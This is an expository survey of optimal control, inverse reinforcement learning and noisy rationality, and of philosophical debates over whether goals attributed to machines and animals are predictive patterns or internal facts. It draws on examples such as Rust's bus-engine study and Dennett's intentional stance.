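# Behaviour as optimal control and the attribution of goals to observed systems

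## Optimal control and the inverse problem

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that studies how to choose actions over time to minimise a total cost. Engineers use it to design controllers for aircraft and machines. Since the 1960s researchers have also studied the inverse problem, in which they observe a system's behaviour, assume it is optimal, and look for the cost it minimises. Neuroscientists do this with arm movements, economists with people's decisions, and AI researchers with drivers and pilots they want a machine to learn from.

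*Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person reaching for a cup of coffee. The hand could travel to the cup along infinitely many paths, yet people's reaches look much alike. One explanation is that people make the movement with the lowest score on a cost function, which gives each movement a number that rises with such things as effort or inaccuracy. "The hand minimises effort" could then be a finding about the person, or at least about the person's motor system, or it could be only a compact description of the path. Choosing between these readings first requires knowing what such a description contains and how researchers arrive at it.

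### From a cost to a behaviour

The *state* is everything about the present that matters for what happens next. In the reach, that is roughly the positions of the hand and the cup and the speed of the hand. An *action* is something the system can do in a state, here a pattern of muscle commands. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state, or the probabilities of several possible next states, from the current state and action. A *policy* (control engineers call it a control law) gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in every state. Unlike a path, a policy also covers what the hand would do if somebody bumped the elbow halfway.

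The *cost function* scores states and actions, and the agent supposedly minimises it. Economists and AI researchers more often use a *reward function*, which the agent supposedly maximises. One is the negative of the other, so the choice makes no substantive difference.

When the next state depends only on the present state and action, these parts make up a *Markov decision process*. A famous example comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, for every bus, Zurcher could keep the engine or replace it. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which grows by the month's miles if he keeps the engine and resets to zero if he replaces it. A replacement costs about $8,000 on average, while keeping the engine means running costs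 that rise with mileage, including the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers aboard.

A new engine pays for itself only over years, so the model must specify how much future costs count relative to present ones. It does this by *discounting*: a cost t months ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the current month counts, and a manager would buy an engine only if it saved its whole price within the month. With γ = 0.9999 a cost ten years away keeps almost 99% of its weight. The discount factor can be hard to estimate, even from ten years of careful records. Rust concluded that Zurcher's data clearly rejected γ = 0 in favour of γ = 0.9999. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, pointed out that the test behind this conclusion had a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and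 found two types of errors in the original analysis.

An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected sum of discounted rewards from every state. Comparing all policies one by one is hopeless for any problem of realistic size. Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, reduces the comparison to a single step:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, the most reward that an agent starting there can expect to collect. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation holds because the best plan from today is a best action now followed by a best plan from wherever that action leads. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that, although V appears on both sides, exactly one V satisfies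 the equation when γ is below 1, and one can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. The optimal action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum. In the simplest version of the bus model, the optimal policy is to keep the engine below a certain mileage and replace it above that mileage.

Control engineers have a favourite special case that needs only pen and paper. Let x be the distance of the hand from its target and u the push that the muscles apply. The dynamics are linear, x′ = Ax + Bu, where x′ is the distance one step later, A is a number for how much of the distance would remain without a push, and B is a number for how strongly the push acts. Each step costs qx² + ru². The weight q sets the price of being off target and the weight r sets the price of effort, and because of the squares a large error costs far more than several small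 ones. The policy that minimises the total is

u = −kx

so that the system pushes back in proportion to its error. The constant k is the *feedback gain*.

The weights q and r determine the gain k. With A = B = 1 and no discounting, let mx² be the lowest possible total cost from distance x. Bellman's equation becomes mx² = minᵤ [ qx² + ru² + m(x + u)² ]. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(m / (r + m))x, so k = m / (r + m), and substituting this back gives m = q + rm / (r + m). With q = r = 1, the gain is about 0.62, so each step removes 62% of the remaining error. Raising the weight on effort to r = 4 lowers the gain to about 0.39, which makes the approach slower and gentler.

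Studies of human movement use the same scheme with many variables, so x and u become lists of numbers and q and r become tables of weights. *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* describes a version in which the controller estimates the state from noisy signals that arrive 50 milliseconds late, then applies the feedback gain to that estimate. The study's simulations fix the effort weight at 1 and vary only the accuracy weights. This loses no generality, because multiplying both kinds of weight by the same number doesn't change the best movement.

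### From a behaviour back to a cost

*The Inactivation Principle* (Berret, Darlot and colleagues, 2008) describes two ways to apply this mathematics to living things. A researcher can pick a cost function, compute the movement that minimises it and compare the result with real movements. Alternatively, the researcher can start with real movements and infer the cost. This second approach is called *inverse optimal control*, and most people in the field regard it as harder.

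In the small example it takes one line. Suppose that an observer knows the dynamics and measures a gain k between 0 and 1. Solving the equations above for the weights gives

q / r = k² / (1 − k)

and a measured gain of 0.39 means that this agent, if it is optimal, puts a quarter as much weight on squared error as on squared effort. Real cases are rarely so kind, and three fields have developed their own ways to deal with them.

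Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion functions make a given policy optimal under given constraints, and found methods of solution for some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the cost functions that make a given control law optimal. He restricted himself to linear dynamics, a linear control law, quadratic costs and a single control variable, and gave explicit conditions for such a control law to be optimal for some quadratic cost. Kalman's question is purely mathematical, because the control law is a known formula and the answer doesn't depend on whether anybody designed the controller to minimise anything.

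In economics, the inverse problem starts from records of past behaviour. Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses, with monthly mileages from December 1974 to May 1985, and Rust fitted his model to 104 of them. In a footnote, he called this the "inverse" of the usual engineering problem, which is to derive a replacement rule from assumed costs. The inner loop of his method solves Bellman's equation for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusts the costs to maximize the probability of the observed replacements. Each trial took about four minutes on an IBM PC of the time.

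Economists infer preferences from behaviour to predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate, so past behaviour shows little about how buyers would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same owners would do under other taxes. In the model, a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on fuel raised revenue, cut emissions and left most citizens better off.

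In machine learning, the problem is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, after reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy through trial, error and reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They proposed using it to teach a machine a skill from an expert whose reward nobody knows how to write down, and to find out which reward function a natural system is optimising, which assumes that there is one. They favoured learning the reward over copying the expert's policy because the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. For example, a driver's preference for short, quiet roads can still be used to choose a detour when the driver's usual route is closed. Rawat and Rust report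 that Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.

### Noisy rationality

All of this assumes optimal behaviour, but real behaviour is never quite optimal. In nearly every problem, Bellman's equation gives one best action per state, so an optimal agent always does the same thing in the same state. Zurcher, however, replaced engines at mileages from 121,300 to 387,300 among 37 buses of the same model and year. A rule with one threshold gives zero probability to any replacement on the wrong side of it, so these records refute the model whatever costs it uses.

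The usual remedy is to let the agent depart from the optimum at random. Rust thought this inconsistent, because the theory then describes a man who optimises while the statistics describe a man who randomly fails to. He supposed instead that Zurcher knew things about each bus that the odometer did not show. Zurcher's decision would then be optimal given everything he knew, and would look random only to an observer who sees mileage and nothing else. When these hidden factors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the probability of each action takes a simple form:

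π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The sum runs over the available actions b. An agent that chooses this way is called *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. Its probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so it chooses better actions more often, and β measures how reliably it does so. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, choice is uniformly random when β = 0 and becomes perfectly optimal as β grows without limit. Between two actions whose values differ by one unit, an agent with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 5 does so more than 99% of the time.

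With such a rule, an imperfect choice no longer invalidates the inference but counts as evidence of a certain strength. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to whole routes. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and assumed that the probability of choosing a route increases exponentially with its desirability. They used a fifth of the usable trips to estimate how much the drivers disliked each type of turn and road, then predicted the remaining routes from origin and destination alone. On average, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The estimated preferences therefore improved prediction, although assuming that drivers take the fastest route already gave most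 of the accuracy.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form from a condition that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. The condition is that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other actions are available. With three or more actions, the odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. Adding value differences must therefore multiply the odds, and if better actions are always likelier, only an exponential function does that. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the same formula by assuming only that a person settles for choices whose average reward is within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β.

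Neither derivation shows that people choose like this. Luce wanted to model human choice, but Pitis offers the condition as a standard for designing artificial agents, and says that it fails when options resemble one another. Suppose that a driver is indifferent between a motorway and a coast road and takes each half the time. If the observer lists the motorway's two nearly identical exits as separate options, the formula raises the motorway's share to two thirds, though nothing about the driver has changed. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses extensions of Luce's rule that group similar options for this reason. The probabilities also depend on whether the driver chooses noisily among whole routes or at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If the noise is in the choice among whole routes, each has a probability of one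 third. If the driver chooses noisily at each junction, according to the best route still open from there, the two routes that share a turn have a probability of a quarter each and the third has a half.

A further ambiguity remains however much data the observer collects. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that Rust's kind of model and the standard model of inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent when their units match. In Rust's kind of model, the agent optimises perfectly and reacts to things that the observer cannot see. In the standard model of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has no extra information and randomises because its objective includes a bonus for varied choices. Both models produce the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. When Zurcher keeps an engine whose mileage alone would justify replacing it, an observer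 cannot tell from his records whether he heard something reassuring in it or was being erratic.

### What a fitted cost function leaves open

There may be no cost function that fits an observed behaviour. In the one-dimensional example, a controller with a gain of 1.2 overshoots its target at every step, which is not optimal for any positive weights on error and effort. When a cost function does fit, it may not be unique. A gain of 0.39 determines only the ratio of the two weights, and Ng and Russell found a large set of rewards that fit in every version of the problem they treated. For arm movements, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) observed in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* that most of the many cost functions researchers had proposed agreed with the data.

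A cost function that reproduces ten years of Zurcher's engine replacements might not predict what he would have done if the price of an engine had doubled. Even if it did, it need not be his. He may have weighed breakdowns against engine prices, or he may have followed a workshop rule of thumb that happened to lead to much the same decisions at both prices.

People disagree about what would make the cost function Zurcher's own goal. Some hold that a system's goal is whatever goal best predicts its behaviour, so a cost function that predicts Zurcher's behaviour well enough is his goal. Others hold that a goal is a fact about the system's internal workings or history, and that a good fit is at most evidence for it. A third group regards the cost function as only a compact way to write down a policy, which adds no information about what the system is trying to achieve.

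## Goals as whatever best predicts behaviour

### Purpose defined by behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose using only what an observer can see from outside, without mentioning minds. An object behaves purposefully if an observer can interpret its behaviour as directed towards a final condition in which it has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition because it corrects its course when the ship turns. This correction is the same kind of feedback as in the controller u = −kx, whose push depends on the remaining error. Some purposeful behaviour also relies on prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Wiener and Bigelow had recently worked on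 aiming anti-aircraft guns, which requires predicting where the pilot will fly next.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definition covers both too much and too little. Nearly everything that moves ends up in a definite relation to something. A clock whose spring runs down at midnight stops just as the new day begins, but nobody would call that its purpose. The definition also leaves out searches for things that aren't there. Somebody who feels around in an empty drawer for matches has a purpose, but there are no matches for the hand to end up in a relation to. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year that purpose means something in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act. Taylor maintained that a purpose requires a desire for something and a belief about how to get it.

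### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed that purposes come with beliefs and desires, but argued that observers attribute these too, to predict behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. An observer who takes the *physical stance* works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will do what its designer, or evolution, shaped it to do. Somebody who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, without knowing whether there are cogs or a chip inside. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predicts the action that would best serve those wants if the beliefs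 were true. People who play chess against a computer do this when they expect it to capture an undefended queen, although they know nothing about its program.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does, and no further fact would make them more genuine. But the stance must also give predictions that would otherwise be unavailable, or available only with far more work. In *True Believers* (1981) he imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay where it is, but anyone could have predicted that without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

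By this standard, systems differ by degree. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of its path unexplained, whereas Newton's laws predict the path. A thermostat, which Dennett considered the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies, is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally short and predict equally well. Another of the paper's examples is the part of the go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. This part only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal of winning at go takes a few words to state.

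Critics suspected that this turns goals into useful fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991) Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. Nobody will find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but statements about where it lies are true or false, and engineers depend on them. He contrasted it with an equally well-defined but useless point, "Dennett's lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost.

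Centres of gravity differ, in Dennett's view, because they belong to a real pattern. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. His illustration was a picture of black and white bars, built from dots, in which random errors had flipped some of the dots. If such a picture has 1,000 dots, listing them one by one takes 1,000 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, one can instead give a short description of the bars and specify the errors in about 81 more bits. With 25% wrong, the errors take about 811 bits, so there is still a saving. With 50% wrong, there is no saving and therefore no pattern. Dennett's reply to the charge of fiction is that the shorter description exists whether or not anybody has noticed it, so the success of the intentional stance doesn't depend on an observer's choice to take it.

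He made the same point with Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would correctly predict each movement of the fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders some shares. Without the intentional stance, they would fail to see that the broker could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market.

### Agents and devices

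Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They observe a system moving around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and compare two kinds of hypothesis about it. A *device* reacts in a fixed way to its last move and the cell in front of it, for example by turning left at every wall. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations and about 280 trillion different tables of reactions. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons, taking one of the best steps with probability 1 − ε and some other step with probability ε. Devices may also make random errors.

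The calculation starts with how probable each hypothesis makes the observed moves. It averages this probability over all the agents, which gives a number A, and over all the devices, which gives a number D. If the two kinds of hypothesis were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

The averaging keeps devices from being favoured as an explanation merely because there are so many of them. Some table of reactions will fit almost any short walk, but it is one among trillions, so it hardly affects the average.

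A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of more than 200 million to one. It repeated the same few reactions, so a large share of the tables fitted its behaviour. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, at more than 900 to one. Another was also classified as an agent, at nearly 100,000 to one, even though it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it at all was strong evidence that the system was trying to.

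Whether a system is judged to be an agent or a device depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. One system set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. Its moves fitted a device better than an agent with a single goal, but they fitted an agent far better than a device once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Another system moved at random for 100 steps, and the formula gave a 92% probability that it was a device. A hypothesis that gave every move a probability of one in four would have predicted the steps slightly better than either kind, but it was not among those considered.

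Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective. But Dennett answered the charge of fiction by appealing to patterns that exist whether or not anyone has thought of them. Orseau and colleagues also consider getting closer to that by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving shorter programs more weight. The devices then include programs that work out the best action for a goal. Any agent is therefore also a device, and its description as a device is longer only by the length of a general planning program. The intentional description's advantage can't exceed that length, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising hypotheses for computing time as well as for length, since a device that has to plan is slow.

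### Interpretations that hold together

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how the system works inside, and ask whether its internal states can consistently stand for beliefs and its outputs for rational choices. They don't compare predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent gets only clues to the state. The observer proposes a POMDP, including a reward, and assigns a belief to each internal state of the system, meaning a probability for every possible hidden state. For the interpretation to hold, the system's new internal state after each input must correspond to exactly the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the previous belief, and its output must always be a best action given its current belief and the proposed reward.

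A robot mouse with a counter can meet both conditions. Suppose there is cheese on either its left or its right. A whiff from the right adds one to the counter, a whiff from the left subtracts one, and the mouse turns right if the count is above zero and left otherwise. If whiffs come from the correct side 80% of the time, each whiff from the right multiplies the odds that the cheese is on the right by four. A count of two then stands for odds of 16 to 1, and counting whiffs is the same as applying Bayes' rule. Turning to the likelier side is the best action for a mouse that wants the cheese.

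The interpretation isn't unique. If the observer supposes that whiffs are correct only 60% of the time, a count of two stands for odds of 2.25 to 1, and the mouse should make exactly the same turns. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the mouse may go on looking for cheese in a room that has none. This also resolves Taylor's example of the empty drawer, because a belief about matches makes sense of the search even if no matches exist.

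McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave out the internal states as well. They start from the system's complete policy, which gives the action it would take, or the probability of each action, after every possible series of inputs. The observer then attributes a goal together with an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. This environment sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see, and the system counts as rational if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. This gives the observer much more freedom than inverse reinforcement learning, which usually takes the dynamics as known and looks only for the reward.

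With so much freedom, every system can be interpreted as optimal for some goal, because one can always suppose that success is equally likely whatever the system does. That interpretation is trivial, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a system's policy is the *only* optimal one for some goal and environment. This holds for all deterministic systems, which never choose at random, and for no others.

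The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) has two parts. If a system sometimes chooses at random, its policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only best one. If the system is deterministic, we can construct an environment in which each step brings success with probability 3/4, as long as every action so far has matched the system's policy. A single departure leads to an environment called "doom", in which success never comes. The system is practically certain to succeed, since the chance of ten steps without success is about one in a million. Any other policy has some chance of ending in doom before the first success, so it does worse.

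A clock is deterministic, so it passes this test as well as any animal could. McGregor and colleagues call the result a "no-go theorem" of a kind, and question whether the method Orseau and colleagues propose can tell agents from other systems. The result does rule out the idea that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour is optimal for something. It is a weaker objection to Dennett, who asks for more than optimality. Describing the environment with doom in it requires writing out the system's whole policy, because the environment penalises every departure from that policy. The description is therefore no shorter than a description of the behaviour and, like the story about the lectern, it fits the behaviour but predicts nothing the observer didn't already know.

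The framework doesn't rank interpretations. McGregor and colleagues list this as a crucial limitation and suspect that the solution involves limits on what an agent can do. They discuss a version of a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form, the driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. He leaves too early if he always turns off, and misses both exits if he never does. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without a memory can do. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal policy once the observer takes the bad memory into account.

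### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude systems that produce a good result by accident. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

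In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares, with ice around it. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will start to choose left.

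The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it wanted to be in the right-hand square only because of the cheese. An observer who merely watched the mouse behave as usual might never learn this.

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, since training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy doesn't adapt. For such systems, part of the evidence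 of a goal is how they were produced.

To use this test, the observer must be able to change how the world works and give the system a chance to learn about the change. A mouse that doesn't know about the worse ice will keep going right, however much it wants the cheese. The result also depends on which variables are in the model. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse wants.

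### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and others. Two of them later worked on a measure of degree, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) present in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It scores how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In a Markov decision process, the goal-directedness of a policy π towards a goal with reward function R is

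G(π, R) = max_β E[ Σ ( log₂ π_β(a | s) − log₂ (1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the policy of a noisily rational agent that pursues R with reliability β, and n is the number of available actions. For each action the system takes, the first logarithm measures how likely that agent would be to take it, and the second measures the same for a random guess. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

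Choosing the β that predicts best allows for clumsy agents, since a system can pursue a goal without being good at it. It also makes the units of reward irrelevant, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. With a fixed β, a mouse that always got the cheese would seem to want it more if the observer assigned the cheese two points instead of one.

Take a mouse with one choice, towards the cheese or away from it, where cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1. A noisily rational mouse turns towards the cheese with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)). If the real mouse does so 80% of the time, the best-fitting β is about 0.69, which makes the predicted probability 80% as well. A random guess has a probability of 1/2, whose logarithm is −1, so the score is

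0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28 bits

If a mouse turns towards the cheese half the time, the best-fitting β is zero, so the goal predicts no better than a coin toss and the score is 0. If the mouse always turns towards the cheese, the prediction keeps improving as β grows, and the score approaches the maximum of 1 bit.

Recording 1,000 turns of the 80% mouse as a list of lefts and rights takes 1,000 bits. The record takes only about 722 bits for somebody who knows where the cheese was each time and that the mouse tends to go for it. The goal saves about 0.28 bits per turn, just as the bars shortened the description of the dots in Dennett's patterns. The score also measures evidence for the goal. Ten turns by this mouse provide about 2.8 bits on average, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 that it is after the cheese rather than moving at random.

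A mouse that never turns towards the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues see little problem with this, since the score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, and a mouse that always avoids cheese isn't doing so by accident. They point out that one can give such scores a minus sign.

In a maze without cheese, the mouse's score is always zero, which is harder to accept. It follows from a proof by MacDermott and colleagues that no system is goal-directed towards something it can't affect. The measure uses the real environment, not the one the mouse believes in, so Taylor's objection applies again: someone who searches an empty drawer for matches scores zero for the goal of finding them, however determined the search. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses the maze without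 cheese as one of several objections to the measure.

MacDermott and colleagues also had to exclude goals like the one in McGregor and colleagues' proof. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They avoid this by scoring only goals about outcomes that the observer chooses, such as where the mouse ends up, and that don't include the system's actions. For the same reason, they warn that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A low score can also mean that the observer chose the wrong outcomes.

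### Goals that predict equally well

The goal with the highest score need not be the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where the agent had to reach a goal region of one to four squares. With four goal squares, the policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimal for. When a program searched for the reward function with the highest score, the policy scored 35.4 on average. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its moves better.

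If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, then this policy's goal was to reach the nearest squares, although the computation that produced it rewarded all four equally. Somebody who holds this view can accept that, because an observer who expects the policy to head for the nearest squares will be right more often than one who thinks its goal is to reach any of the four. But the score covers only situations the policy normally encounters, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict well there and fail elsewhere.

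That experiment had a winner, but the robot mouse with the counter can be interpreted as having either of two opposite goals. It could want the cheese and believe that whiffs usually come from the side where the cheese is, or it could want to avoid the cheese and believe that whiffs usually come from the opposite side. Under the second interpretation, a high count means that the cheese is probably on the left, so the mouse turns right to avoid it. Both interpretations meet Biehl and Virgo's conditions, and they predict the same turn after every possible series of whiffs. They are about equally short, so a preference for simple descriptions is little help in choosing between them. Changing the effects of the mouse's actions doesn't help either, because this mouse never learns from what happens after it turns.

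An observer could reject the second interpretation because it attributes false beliefs about whiffs. But if the view required attributed beliefs to be true, it would no longer work as an answer to Taylor, whose searcher also has a false belief.

Dennett accepted such cases. In *Real Patterns* he allowed that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person, and make somewhat different predictions, without any deeper fact about which of them was right. Both would have found a real pattern, much as one person might describe a noisy picture with a simple rule that makes many errors, and another with a complicated rule that makes few. For the robot mouse, this means that there is no fact about whether it is looking for the cheese or running away from it. This is easier to believe of a robot this simple than of a person, who can usually say which of the two he is doing.

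## Goals as states inside the system or products of its history

Realists about goals think there is a fact about whether the robot mouse is looking for the cheese or running away from it, and that its behaviour is only evidence of that fact. According to Dennett, a realist thinks that asking whether somebody has a particular belief is like asking whether they have caught a particular virus. The answer depends on what is inside them, and observers can often guess it well. On Dennett's own view, which he reluctantly called interpretationism, the question is more like asking whether somebody has style or talent.

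Some realists think a system's goals depend on its internal workings, and others think they depend on its history, so the two groups can reach different conclusions about the same machine.

### Two systems with the same behaviour

The best-known argument for looking inside a system is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued that a machine could reply sensibly to anything a person might type and still not be intelligent. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so an enormous team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. Block's machine stores this list. When somebody types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far.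 It would talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only looks things up.

The same argument works for goals, with a much smaller list. Suppose a robot stands on an open floor of 5 × 5 squares, with cheese on another square. The robot contains a planner, which works out a shortest route to the cheese and takes the first step. The robot and the cheese can be placed in 25 × 24 = 600 ways. An engineer could run the planner on each placement, record its moves, and put the list into a second robot that has no planner. The two robots would then have the same policy. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness would give them the same score, because it depends only on the policy and the environment.

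A realist who looks inside will say that only the first robot moves right because this leads to the cheese. Its program contains a line that specifies what to achieve. If the engineer changes that line from "reach the cheese" to "stay two squares away from the cheese", the robot works out new moves. The second robot has no such line, so the engineer would have to correct about 200 entries in its list. People often classify behaviour by its cause in this way. As Block remarks elsewhere, the same series of movements may be throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if it has another.

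Dennett, who commented on an early version of Block's paper in 1978, objected that intelligence consists in responding sensibly without an explosive growth in searching. Block estimated that an hour's conversation could go in about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. The robot's list grows in the same way. It needs about 5 billion entries if each of the remaining 23 squares may contain a wall, and about 10⁴⁰ on a floor of 11 × 11 squares, while the planner's program stays the same length.

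Block replied that his machine only has to be conceivable, since the dispute is about what intelligence is. He added that a ban on explosive searching is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who accepts the ban accepts his conclusion. That seems right, but the condition rules out little besides giant lists. An observer who has watched a robot find cheese in thousands of unfamiliar mazes can be confident, without opening it, that it has no such list. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test at all. But a list is still a good explanation of a robot's behaviour on a small floor that never changes.

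McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the list is as unintelligent as it looks. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results, and a computer could do this automatically to a whole program. If the original program was intelligent, the faster version may still be. Likewise, the second robot's 600 moves are the stored result of a planner's search for cheese.

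An interpretationist can also accept that both robots want the cheese. Anyone predicting where either robot will go should predict the cheese, and knowing which one has the planner would not improve the prediction. That knowledge becomes useful if somebody moves the robots to a floor of 6 × 6 squares, where the planner still works but the list has no entry for many positions. An interpretationist can count this as a difference in behaviour, but an observer who has seen only the small floor could learn about it in advance only by looking inside the robots.

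### What has to be inside

A realist who looks for goals inside a system must find more than a representation of the outcome. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that believing that a war has broken out is very different from having this as a goal, although both involve representing the same event. He wants researchers to read *propositional attitudes* from AI systems, which include both the content and the system's attitude to it, such as belief or desire.

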